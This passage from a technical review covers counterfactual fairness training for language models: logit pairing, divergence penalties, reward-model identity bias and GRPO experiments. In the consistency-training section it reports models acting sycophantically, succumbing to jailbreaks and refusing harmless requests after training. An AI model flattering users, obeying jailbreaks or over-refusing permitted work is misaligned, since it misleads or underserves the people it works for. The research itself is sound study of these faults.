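Free-form answers need a different method, because the divergences that Yang and colleagues use depend on the probabilities of a few fixed options. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) represents sampled responses as embeddings, lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. It then tests whether changing the prompt shifts the responses by more than their normal variation. Testers could apply this method to both an identity change and a paraphrase, then compare the two shifts.

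### When any rewording would have changed the answer

Suppose a model misdiagnoses a woman but would have given the right diagnosis if the prompt had described a man, or if it had said "fairly" instead of "somewhat". Her diagnosis is no less wrong because rewording would also have corrected it. The model still violates counterfactual token fairness on her prompt, since that condition makes no exception for outputs that other changes to the prompt would also alter. An average gender effect of zero wouldn't help her either, which is why Kusner and colleagues rejected a rule based on averages.

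Her discovery does bear on what kind of fault the model has. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) distinguishes profiling, in which cues about a group affect decisions, from arbitrariness, in which decisions depend on irrelevant wording, the order of options or sampling noise. It treats arbitrariness as a wrong in its own right. In the paper's tests, the monetary decision differed in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases when the same complaint was written in two styles.

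If the model's answers change arbitrarily with wording, a man with the same symptoms as a woman runs a similar risk of a wrong answer, and training the model to ignore gender would not fix most of the problem. Averaging over several wordings may not help much either. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, averaging over three styles reduced disagreement between monetary decisions by less than one percentage point.

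Sensitivity to wording can also harm one group more than another, because people from different groups may write differently. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, reading level predicted the answers. A model could therefore pass the paraphrase test for explicit identity terms and still give worse advice to a group whose members tend to phrase questions in a particular way.

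## How does training with a divergence penalty work?

Training adjusts a model's internal weights to lower a number called the loss. A divergence penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows as the outputs for the two arms of a counterfactual pair move apart:

total loss = main loss + λ × divergence between the arms.

The main loss measures how well the model does its ordinary job, such as predicting the next word of a news article. λ sets how much of that performance can be lost to make the arms more alike. The penalty is zero whenever everyone gets the same answer, even if that answer is useless or ignores identity where it matters. Only the main loss and the choice of pairs discourage such answers.

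### Logit pairing in a toxicity classifier

Garg and colleagues added a term of this kind to a toxicity classifier, which computes a single logit g(x) for a comment x and converts it into a probability f(x). If J is the ordinary classification loss and y is the correct label, they minimised

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where x′ is a copy of the comment with its identity terms replaced at random. They called this counterfactual logit pairing. The baseline classifier's 98% for "Some people are gay" corresponds to a logit of 3.9, and its 2% for "Some people are straight" to −3.9. With λ = 5, that pair would add about 39 to the loss, ten times the ordinary loss for wrongly rating the first sentence 98% toxic.

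Logit pairing was compared with two simpler methods. Blinding replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds swapped comments to the training data with their original labels. All the classifiers were trained on Wikipedia comments, with 35 identity terms available for swapping and 12 others held back for testing. In the table, the gap is the average difference in predicted toxicity between short, non-toxic comments and their swapped versions.

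| Method | Gap, trained terms | Gap, held-out terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 98% | 2% |
| Blinding | 0.000 | 0.090 | 61% | 61% |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 82% | 11% |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 14% | 14% |

Blinding closes the gap by construction, but here it did so partly by giving the sentence about straight people a high toxicity score. Augmentation changed little, probably because its loss doesn't directly compare the two predictions. Logit pairing gave both sentences a low score and nearly eliminated the gap for terms used in training, but it reduced the gap by only about a sixth for other terms.

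Overall performance hardly changed. The AUC, which is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But logit pairing detected fewer of the toxic comments that contained identity terms. It missed 83 that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged 27 of the 83, and none of the 20, to be asymmetric counterfactuals, like "That's so gay", where the identity term is part of what makes the comment toxic.

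After logit pairing, the classifier largely stopped distinguishing between identity terms, which helps explain these losses. The average cosine similarity between the terms' embeddings was 0.25 in the baseline and 0.87 after logit pairing, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

Garg and colleagues tried to protect asymmetric cases by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but this didn't work. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, and with λ = 5 the similarity between identity terms still rose to 0.81. The model uses the same word embeddings for all comments, so penalizing non-toxic comments also changed its predictions for toxic ones.

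### Early penalties for language models

Three groups applied penalties to language models in 2019. Their models are obsolete, but newer penalties can have the same problems the studies found.

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, compared two words at the same position instead of two prompts. For G pairs of words such as "woman" and "man", their penalty at each position was

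(1/G) Σᵢ |ln [P(fᵢ) / P(mᵢ)]|,

where fᵢ and mᵢ are the female and male words of pair i. They trained a small model on Daily Mail articles and gave it sentences such as "The doctor is a", followed by a gendered word. In the baseline model, the probabilities of the two words in a pair typically differed by a factor of about four. Augmentation reduced this to a factor of two, and the penalty with λ = 1 made the probabilities almost exactly equal.

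The penalty made the model slightly worse at predicting new text, raising its perplexity from 117.8 to 121.0. A perplexity of 118 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 118 equally likely words. Combining the penalty with augmentation gave the lowest bias on every measure, with a perplexity of 118.0.

However, this penalty applies even when the text has already established someone's gender. After "My mother is a kind", it would still push the probabilities of "man" and "woman" closer together. Qian and colleagues suggest a context-aware version as future work. They also point out that some gendered words, such as "pregnant", have no counterpart.

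An earlier penalty acted on word embeddings rather than probabilities. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, found that it reduced bias only up to a certain weight. Above that weight, the model became unstable and perplexity rose. When Qian and colleagues tested this method, it left the gendered words about six times as far apart as in the baseline.

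Huang and colleagues wanted to equalise the sentiment of whole continuations. Sampling enough text to estimate sentiment at every training step would have cost too much, so they used the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. If h(x) is the average of the last two layers' hidden states after the identity term, their embedding penalty was

1 − cos(h(x), h(x′)).

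This penalises every difference that the identity term makes to the hidden states, including relevant ones. The second method therefore passed the hidden states through a small sentiment classifier and penalised only the difference between the classifier's internal features for the two arms.

The sentiment penalty worked well, judged by human ratings of the text. The Wasserstein-1 distance between continuations about designers and accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056, about the distance expected by chance with 50 continuations per prompt. For Libya and Iceland, it fell from 0.291 to 0.155.

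A strong penalty could damage the text with little change in perplexity. In one test with first names, an embedding penalty with λ = 100 barely changed perplexity (from 18.9 to 18.6) but cut the share of continuations that mentioned the name from 53.5% to 0.2%. With λ = 1,000, another model produced almost identical text about new jobs as a sheriff and as a designer. Both continuations began "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart", which suits neither job. The model had learned to ignore the term, as Huang and colleagues had warned. Sentiment penalties generally kept the text more relevant for a similar gain in fairness.

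### A penalty on every token

Demir and colleagues describe a current version that compares next-token distributions directly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a counterfactual pair, x and x′, and sample a response y to one of the prompts from the model in its current state.
2. Run the model on x followed by y, and again on x′ followed by the same y. This gives two next-token distributions, qₜ and qₜ′, at every position t, both conditional on the same prefix.
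3. Compute the JSD between qₜ and qₜ′ at each position.
4. Average these values over the response.
5. Multiply the average by λ and add it to the main loss.

In symbols, with |y| for the number of tokens in the response,

L = L_main + λ E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ JSD(qₜ, qₜ′) ].

The main loss in their experiments came from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and makes the better ones more likely. The penalty can use the same responses, so it needs no extra sampling, but the model has to process each response a second time with the other prompt.

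Suppose a user asks for salary advice and the response so far is "Open with a figure that is". Consider a model with only three possible next tokens:

| Next token | Male arm | Female arm | Average | Gradient, male arm | Gradient, female arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ambitious | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.069 | −0.069 |
| fair | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.032 | +0.016 |
| modest | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.038 | +0.053 |

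The KL divergence from the average is 0.057 nats for the male arm and 0.053 for the female arm, so the JSD is 0.055. The gradient columns show how fast the JSD would rise if the logit of that token increased. For a token with probability pᵢ in one arm and mᵢ in the average M, the gradient is

½ pᵢ [ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) − KL(P ‖ M)].

Training moves logits in the direction that lowers the loss. The penalty therefore makes "ambitious" less likely for the man and more likely for the woman, with almost equal force. The model uses the same weights for both prompts, so an actual update also changes many other predictions.

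Suppose the response has 200 tokens and the JSD averages 0.005 nats at the other 199. The average over all positions is then 0.00525. Demir and colleagues used λ = 0.1, at which the penalty adds 0.000525 to the loss. Only about 5% of that penalty comes from the word that sets how much to ask for. The rest comes from small differences elsewhere, some of which may be harmless.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, apply the penalty at a single position but compare more than two groups. With n prompts that differ only in the demographic term, they minimise

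(1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ average of all n distributions),

which is the ordinary JSD when n = 2. They evaluated the result on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which a score of 50 means that a model prefers the stereotyped sentence half the time. On gender, Llama 2's score fell from 60.3 to 54.1 and that of BERT, an older model, fell from 58.0 to 50.0. On race, BERT's score went from 58.1 to 47.5, slightly past the target. Such scores come from comparing probabilities for fixed sentences, so they don't show how the models would write a whole answer. Demir and colleagues found that the token-level penalty did much better on forced-choice tests than on free-form answers.

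### KL divergence or JSD?

The effect of a token-level penalty depends partly on which divergence it uses. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) favors JSD as a measurement because it is symmetric, bounded, and numerically stable when two distributions barely overlap. These properties are also useful in training. Suppose a token has a probability of 1% in one arm and one in a million in the other. It contributes 0.092 nats to the KL divergence from the first arm to the second, but only 0.0035 to the JSD. A KL penalty can therefore put much of its pressure on tokens that the model rarely produces.

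That token contributes almost nothing to the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the second arm to the first. The direction of KL therefore determines which tokens contribute most to the penalty. If one arm serves as a fixed teacher, KL from teacher to student mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. KL from student to teacher mainly penalises it for giving too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

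A drawback of JSD is that its gradient nearly vanishes when the two arms disagree almost completely. If a model approves a loan with probability 0.9 in one arm and 0.1 in the other, the JSD gradient on the approval logit is about 0.10. At 0.999 and 0.001, the disagreement is worse, but the gradient is only 0.0035, nearly 30 times smaller. With KL from a fixed teacher, the gradient on the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is close to 1 in size in this second case.

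The same study of implicit personalisation found that a few tokens can account for most of the difference between next-token distributions. In the high-divergence cases its researchers inspected, 20 tokens out of a vocabulary of at least 33,000 accounted for over 90% of the JSD. Most of these tokens began words associated with the identity in the prompt, and few were common function words. This is encouraging because a penalty would act mostly on content at such positions. However, these measurements covered only the first token of each response, and compared prompts that mentioned an identity with neutral ones.

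### Teachers, prefixes, weights and pairs

Demir and colleagues compute both distributions from the model being trained, so neither arm is a fixed teacher. In the loan example, the penalty alone would pull approval rates of 90% and 10% towards each other, but it would be equally low at any shared rate, including zero, so where they end up depends on the main loss. Using the first arm as a frozen teacher would pull the second towards 90%, which makes the result more predictable but requires someone to decide which group's treatment is right.

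The penalty can only compare distributions after text that the training procedure has sampled, so the source of the prefixes matters. If all the responses came from the male arm, the penalty would rarely cover a passage that the model writes only for women, such as a paragraph about gender inclusion in a job description. Demir and colleagues avoid this by sampling from both arms. They also take new samples as the model changes, because a fixed collection of responses would gradually stop resembling what the model writes.

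The effect of a given weight λ depends on the penalty it multiplies. In the salary example, KL from the male arm to the female arm is 0.220 nats, about four times the JSD, so the same λ would make a KL penalty proportionally larger. JSD also has a maximum value, so with λ = 0.1, Demir and colleagues' penalty can never add more than 0.069 to the loss, however different the arms are, and a large enough gain in reward can outweigh it. Garg and colleagues could control how far the gap closed by changing the weight. For trained terms, the gap was 0.071 with λ = 0.05 and 0.007 with λ = 1.

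The penalty should also leave out pairs whose prompts call for different answers. Demir and colleagues used a model to label 2,582 pairs, and trained with the penalty only on pairs from the 1,737 that it labelled as needing the same answer. This may not be enough, since the penalty used by Garg and colleagues also affected comments that they had left out.

### Training towards a clean prompt

Consistency training instead treats one prompt as the standard and trains the model to answer the other in the same way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to make models ignore misleading text, such as a user's mistaken opinion or a role-play that asks for dangerous instructions. The standard is a clean prompt, which contains only the request, and the other is a wrapped prompt, which adds the misleading text.

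In one version, bias-augmented consistency training, the original model answers the clean prompt. Researchers then train the model to produce that answer, y, to the wrapped prompt by minimising

−Σₜ ln P(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Averaged over answers sampled from the original model, this penalty equals the KL divergence from the clean arm to the wrapped arm, plus a constant that training can't change. It is therefore a KL penalty with a frozen teacher, computed on prefixes the teacher generated. Unlike the JSD penalty, it uses only the sampled token at each position, not the whole distribution, so the training signal is noisier but simpler to compute.

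On one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, this training cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also more often refused harmless requests that looked dangerous. Irpan and colleagues took the target answers from the model itself because a fixed set goes out of date. Training on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, for nearly every model they tested.

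Their second version acts on the activations, the model's internal states. Write h for the activations at layer l and position t. Activation consistency training minimises the average over layers and positions of

‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. Only the text at the end that both prompts share counts, since training on all positions made the model unstable. This version reduced sycophancy about as well as the first, but was less effective against jailbreaks.

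Training on answers moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while training on activations barely improved the match between answers. A penalty on hidden states, such as Huang and colleagues' embedding penalty, may therefore not have the same effect as a penalty on outputs.

None of these experiments involved identity terms. A researcher could apply consistency training to identity terms by using a prompt without one as the clean prompt. But Tonneau and colleagues found that some models treat the user as White when the prompt has no identity term, and the training would then teach these models to answer everyone as if they were White. More generally, Irpan and colleagues note that the method relies on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the training could make already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

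### What the model learns to ignore

The 2019 warning about ignoring relevant information also applies to newer methods. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models with four methods on the same multiple-choice questions. Some prompts contained a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Two of the methods came from Irpan and colleagues. The third matches patterns of attention inside the model. The fourth, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), matches how often the model gives the suggested answer. This method is close to a decision-level condition because it leaves the wording of the response free.

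All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but correct hints lost about as much influence. Gupta and colleagues point out that each loss is lowest when the model ignores the hint. Making the training targets depend on whether the hint was correct mostly weakened the effect without making it selective. Similarly, a model trained this way on identity terms might stop using a patient's sex even when a diagnosis depends on it.

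The position of the hint also mattered. During training, the hint always came before the question. In a comparison that adjusted for how strongly the untrained model followed each hint, activation training removed 82% of the harmful influence on Llama 3.1 8B when the hint came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. If identity terms behave the same way, training on prompts that begin "I am a woman" may do little for prompts that mention gender at the end, so a test of the trained model should put the term in several places.

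### Penalties without counterfactual pairs

Most of these penalties require someone to write the pairs, which is not always possible. With only ordinary texts labelled by group, a researcher can instead penalise differences between the model's predictions for each group. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right comparison then depends on the causal structure of the data.

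Let Z be the attribute that should not matter, Y the true label and f(X) the prediction from a text X. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant if changing Z, with whatever effects this has on the text, leaves the prediction unchanged. They prove that such a predictor must have one of two statistical properties:

- If the label causes the text, f(X) must be independent of Z among texts with the same label Y. For example, a reviewer's opinion of a film determines both the star rating and what the review says.
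- If the text causes the label, and Z and Y are related only through the text or a shared cause, f(X) must be independent of Z overall. For example, readers decide whether to mark a product review as helpful after reading it.

When Z is a protected attribute, the first property is equalised odds and the second is demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness can therefore imply either group criterion, depending on how the data were generated.

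The wrong penalty can make a model less accurate. Suppose fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to all films. Accurate predictions of ratings will then be higher, on average, for reviews of romantic comedies. A penalty that forces the average predictions for different genres to be equal would penalize accurate predictions, but one that compares only reviews with the same rating would not.

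Veitch and colleagues tested this with clothing reviews, using the reviewer's score as the label. They altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal, then changed the signal to see whether predictions flipped. With the penalty that matched the causal structure, 1.4% of predictions flipped. The lowest rate with the mismatched penalty was 2.8%, and achieving it reduced accuracy. In another test, where the type of product influenced the text, the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than they were with no penalty.

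Even the correct penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, because a predictor can have the required statistical property and still change its prediction when an individual text is changed. Training on counterfactual pairs avoids this problem because it compares the predictions for the two texts directly. It also doesn't require a choice between the two group penalties. Veitch and colleagues caution that good pairs can be hard to obtain for text and that models may not generalise well from them. They are also unsure how their causal approach would extend to tasks such as question answering, where the output is more complicated than a single label.

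## Does matching token distributions make free-form answers fairer?

Demir and colleagues trained one small model in five ways and compared the results on forced-choice tests and free-form answers. The version trained with the JSD penalty on next-token distributions did well on the forced-choice tests, but its free-form answers still treated groups differently. A likely reason is that the reward model used in training scores a response higher when it suits the identity in the prompt, and the penalty doesn't remove that incentive.

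### A starting model with little bias

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 prompts. They took the prompts from conversations that never refer to a person, so that this stage would add as little demographic bias as possible. The resulting model treated the two arms of a pair almost alike, but its answers were not very helpful.

They then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, using only counterfactual pairs that call for the same answer. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and a reward model called Skywork gives each response a score, r. GRPO standardises these scores within the group:

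standardised reward = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then favours responses with positive values. One run used ordinary GRPO with only this reward, and the other four added something that connects the two arms.

### What the reward model favours

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people preferred one response, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. Skywork's training minimises

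−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for one prompt. Adding 10 to every score for that prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so scores for different prompts have no common scale. GRPO doesn't need one because it standardises each prompt's scores separately, which also means it never compares the two arms.

Demir and colleagues tested how identity affects Skywork's scores by scoring the same responses under both prompts of each pair. They used only responses with no words that would have to change with the person's race or gender. The table shows how much higher the score was under the white or male prompt.

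| Responses | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Sampled for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| All | 0.243 | 0.236 |

On average, the same response scored about 0.24 higher under a white or male prompt. This doesn't affect GRPO, because standardising the scores removes any shift shared by every response in a group. But the advantage was larger for responses the model had written for the white or male prompt. Half the difference between the first two rows is the bonus a response receives when it is scored under the prompt it was written for, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus can change which response in a group scores best, so GRPO doesn't remove it.

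For example, suppose a warm reply scores 5.2 and a direct one 5.0 under the female prompt, but they score 5.3 and 5.5 under the male prompt. If these are the only two responses in each group, the standardised rewards are +1 for warm and −1 for direct under the female prompt, and the reverse under the male prompt. Standardising removes the male prompt's higher average, but training now teaches the model to be warm to women and direct to men. It also turns a difference of only 0.2 into the largest possible contrast between two responses.

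The measured bonus may underestimate the bonus for answers in general, because it excludes responses that explicitly mention race or gender. Other reward models besides Skywork have this kind of weakness. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) added "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of otherwise identical responses, and the reward models' preferences shifted. People don't normally write this way, but only the added sentence could explain the shift.

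### Four ways to connect the arms

Response Matching adds the JSD penalty on next-token distributions to the GRPO loss with a weight of 0.1. The other three methods compare rewards instead.

Reward Symmetrization scores each response under both prompts and uses the average:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

Here τ is the rule-based swap of gendered or racial words that makes the response fit the other prompt. The method averages the scores under the two prompts, so a response that scores well only under its own prompt loses credit. But the method doesn't penalise the gap between the two scores. A response with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.

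Reward Expectation Matching penalises a gap directly. If μ is the average reward for responses to x, and μ′ is the average for responses to x′, it minimises

½ (μ − μ′)².

GRPO needs a reward for each response, not one number for the pair, so Demir and colleagues work out how the penalty changes with the model's weights. Its gradient is (μ − μ′)∇μ − (μ − μ′)∇μ′. The first term concerns responses in the first arm, and gives each of them a weight equal to the gap times its own reward. The training reward for response i in that arm becomes

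standardised reward − α (r̄₋ᵢ − r̄′)(rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ).

Here r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other responses in the same arm, r̄′ is the average reward in the other arm, and α is 0.1. Including response i in r̄₋ᵢ would bias the result, because the response would influence both the estimated gap and its own weight. Subtracting r̄₋ᵢ from rᵢ keeps the size of the correction from depending on the general level of scores in the arm, and does not change the expected gradient.

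Suppose the other responses in the first arm have an average reward of 6 and the responses in the second arm average 4. A response in the first arm with a reward of 8 loses 0.4, and one with a reward of 5 gains 0.2. The method therefore closes the gap partly by favouring worse responses in the arm that scores higher. This is especially undesirable if the gap comes from a bias in the reward model. Skywork scores identical responses about 0.24 higher under white and male prompts, so the method would lower the quality of answers to white and male users even if both arms received the same answers.

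Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids this problem by making each comparison under a single prompt:

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

If x is the female prompt, the first term compares responses written for the woman with responses written for the man, after τ has changed the gendered words in the man's responses. The second term does the same under the male prompt. Any amount the reward model adds to every score for a prompt now cancels, but the own-prompt bonus still counts as a gap.

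The penalty can be zero even when the answers differ, because it compares only average rewards. If the reward model scores advice to ask for $120,000 the same as advice to ask for $110,000, the method does nothing to stop the model from giving the higher figure to men and the lower one to women.

### What happened to the answers

All five runs achieved similar rewards on prompts that mention no person, so connecting the arms did little harm to general quality. Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions. It was also the least accurate on the equal-treatment questions in Difference Awareness, a multiple-choice test of whether a model can tell when group differences matter.

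Demir and colleagues had three other language models grade free-form answers on four criteria: whether the advice would stay the same if the person's identity changed, whether the answer assumed the same level of ability, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it avoided unprompted comments on identity. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching had the highest overall score. Response Matching scored well below that, despite its good results on forced-choice tests.

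The model trained with Response Matching produced the two answers about a change management executive, which differed much more than their next-token distributions did. The answer about a man included a note that the term "Male Change Management Executive" is outdated and potentially discriminatory. The answer about a woman included a claim that women excel at the job because they have more empathy and listen better. The graders gave the pair 27 out of 100.

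Even the divergence between outputs is a poor guide to how fair an answer looks. These are the published samples for Response Matching and Reward Symmetrization, with the grade for whichever arm scored lower:

| Request | Method | Grade out of 100 | Output JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of an executive | Response Matching | 26.6 | 0.265 |
| Role of an executive | Reward Symmetrization | 37.5 | 0.290 |
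| Disneyland rides for a child | Response Matching | 64.1 | 0.234 |
| Disneyland rides for a child | Reward Symmetrization | 71.9 | 0.269 |
| Saving money | Response Matching | 57.8 | 0.275 |
| Choosing a mortgage | Reward Symmetrization | 68.8 | 0.228 |

For both requests that appear twice, the pair with the larger divergence received the better grade. Six hand-picked samples can't establish a general pattern, but they show that more similar text is not always fairer.

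Response Matching may have fallen short for at least two reasons. The penalty averages over all tokens, so the few that begin a remark about identity have little effect on it. Its weight of 0.1 may also be too low to offset the reward for tailored answers. Demir and colleagues chose that weight after a preliminary sweep, so the main results don't show how a stronger penalty would have performed.

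Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes but added whole paragraphs about identity. A man who asked about fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages received a general comparison, while a woman who asked the same question was also told that fixed rates are safer for women because of their lower average incomes and career interruptions. Demir and colleagues suspect that the reward model gives such commentary high scores under both prompts, in which case averaging the two scores would not discourage it.

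The remaining failures of Transformed Reward Expectation Matching were mostly disclaimers and unrequested comments. When asked how to help a Black grandmother find a Medicare plan, the model trained with ordinary GRPO said she needed "culturally competent, patient-centered support". It gave no such advice for a white grandmother. The model trained with the transformed method gave much the same practical advice for both, and its grade was 95, versus 47 for ordinary GRPO.

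No method kept the model as even-handed as it was before GRPO. Reward Expectation Matching, for example, ended with a DiscrimEval gap far above the starting model's. With the transformed method, responses written for a group still scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher under that group's prompt than responses swapped in from the other group. Before GRPO, the two sets of scores were nearly equal. However, the starting model may have been even-handed partly because its answers were too unhelpful to contain much tailored advice.

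### How reliable are the grades?

Each grader saw one prompt and its response, but not the response to the other prompt, so it had to imagine how the response should look if the person's identity changed. A grader can spot a stereotype or an odd remark about race this way, but not a difference that shows up only when the two responses are compared, such as two reasonable but unequal salary figures. The grades therefore measure visible signs of tailoring more than differences between the two responses.

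The raw agreement rate also overstates how consistent the graders were. All three gave the same score, from 0 to 4, to 81% of the starting model's responses, but most scores were near the top of the scale, so they would often have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, averaged only 0.26, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging grades over many responses reduces random errors, but it would not remove a bias that all three graders share.

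The experiment covered one 4-billion-parameter model, one reward model and two attributes, each with only two values (Black or white, and female or male). Larger models or other reward models might behave differently.

### Does reinforcement learning increase bias or reduce it?

Demir and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning amplifies bias, but Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI had reported the opposite in 2024. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning and found that harmful gender stereotypes were 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. They used 18 tasks chosen partly because they had shown bias, along with a random sample of chats. Based on a line fitted to the results, the rate after reinforcement learning was about a fifth of the rate before. Other changes made after supervised fine-tuning may have contributed to the drop.

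OpenAI's models had clear biases before reinforcement learning, so there was room for improvement. The Meta model began with almost no difference between the arms, so training could hardly reduce it further. For the prompt "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini gave Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants, and gave Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final version gave both of them the result of dividing 44 by 4, which is 11. Some of the improvement may come from answers becoming correct, because a question with one right answer leaves little room for stereotypes.

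*Aligning to What?* (2025) provides some separate evidence that the starting point matters. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train Llama 3 8B on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and measured the model's covert biases, meaning its associations with speakers of different groups. These biases changed less if the model had first gone through supervised fine-tuning.

The studies also used different identity terms. OpenAI varied a stored first name, whereas most of the Meta prompts stated the identity, as in "I'm a black person". An explicit statement is harder to overlook and gives the model more reason to comment. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the name came with a system message stating that the profile "is not relevant to 99% of requests", and reinforcement learning may have made the model better at following that instruction. The three newer models received the name through ChatGPT's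 memory feature instead.

The two measures also count different things. OpenAI's measures whether the difference between two replies would be a harmful stereotype, while Meta's judges grade a single reply and mark it down for any unrequested comment about identity, even a well-meant one. A paragraph on why gender doesn't matter in management would receive a low grade from Meta's judges, but might not count as a harmful stereotype in OpenAI's test. A model could therefore improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Similarly, in Meta's experiment, the model trained with ordinary GRPO showed less bias than the starting model on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, but its free-form answers received lower grades on every criterion.

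A third result is that later training barely changes bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of language models from different points in training. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model, bias rose most sharply during the first 7% of pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, then stayed roughly level through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. However, the paper used CrowS-Pairs and a similar test set, StereoSet, which can't show whether the model has started to add different advice for different people. The final stage also rewarded answers that software can verify, which leaves less room to reward tailored answers than a reward model does.

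Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing must begin in pre-training. That may be true of the associations they measured, but the four Meta runs that connected the arms show that changes to later training can also affect free-form answers.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined free-form stories that OLMo 3 7B, a newer model in the same family, wrote about workers in 15 occupations after each stage of training. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, later training made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations compared with the base model. For women, the increase was only 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and was not significant after DPO or reinforcement learning. When the prompt left gender open, training affected stories about men and women similarly. This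 fits the idea that an explicit identity term brings out differences that weaker signals do not.

When the model had to choose the gender, it became more likely to write about a woman at each training stage. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The base model received a differently worded prompt because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, so wording could explain part of the first increase. The later stages all used the same prompt, and the odds still rose by 36% between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7% more female than male words in the fine-tuning data, which is too small a difference to explain the shift.

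These results suggest that reinforcement learning can correct a model that starts out with erratic, stereotyped answers, but can add bias to a nearly neutral model if the reward favours tailored responses. None of these studies varied the starting model, the identity terms and the measure separately, so they don't show how much each contributes to the disagreement.

### Training a fairer reward model

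If the reward model encourages unequal answers, another option is to change it before using it for training. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) defines a fair reward model as one that gives nearly the same average reward to every group. This has the same problem as Reward Expectation Matching, because a gap between average scores for different prompts may not reflect a real difference in quality.

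Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, compare probabilities instead. For each pair of responses, their reward model estimates the probability that people would prefer the response they actually chose. Their method, FARO, averages this probability over each group's comparisons and minimises the usual reward-model loss subject to limits on how much the averages can differ. During training, the weight on each limit rises while the model exceeds it, so nobody has to set the weight in advance.

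One version of FARO requires qᵢ to be similar for all groups, which is a form of demographic parity. Another, which Choi and colleagues call counterfactual fairness, requires this only among people who share an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age:

|qᵢₖ − qⱼₖ| ≤ μ for all groups i and j and every value k of that attribute.

This condition compares different people and never changes anyone's identity, so despite its name, it isn't the one Kusner and colleagues defined. A reward model could favour warm replies for women and direct replies for men, match human preferences equally well for both, and still satisfy all of these limits. FARO therefore may not remove the own-prompt bonus that caused trouble in the Meta experiment.

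Choi and colleagues also present a theorem that fairness carries over from the reward to the language model. It states that training with a FARO reward produces a model at least as fair as training with an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. The proof starts from the best possible response distribution for a given reward:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β),

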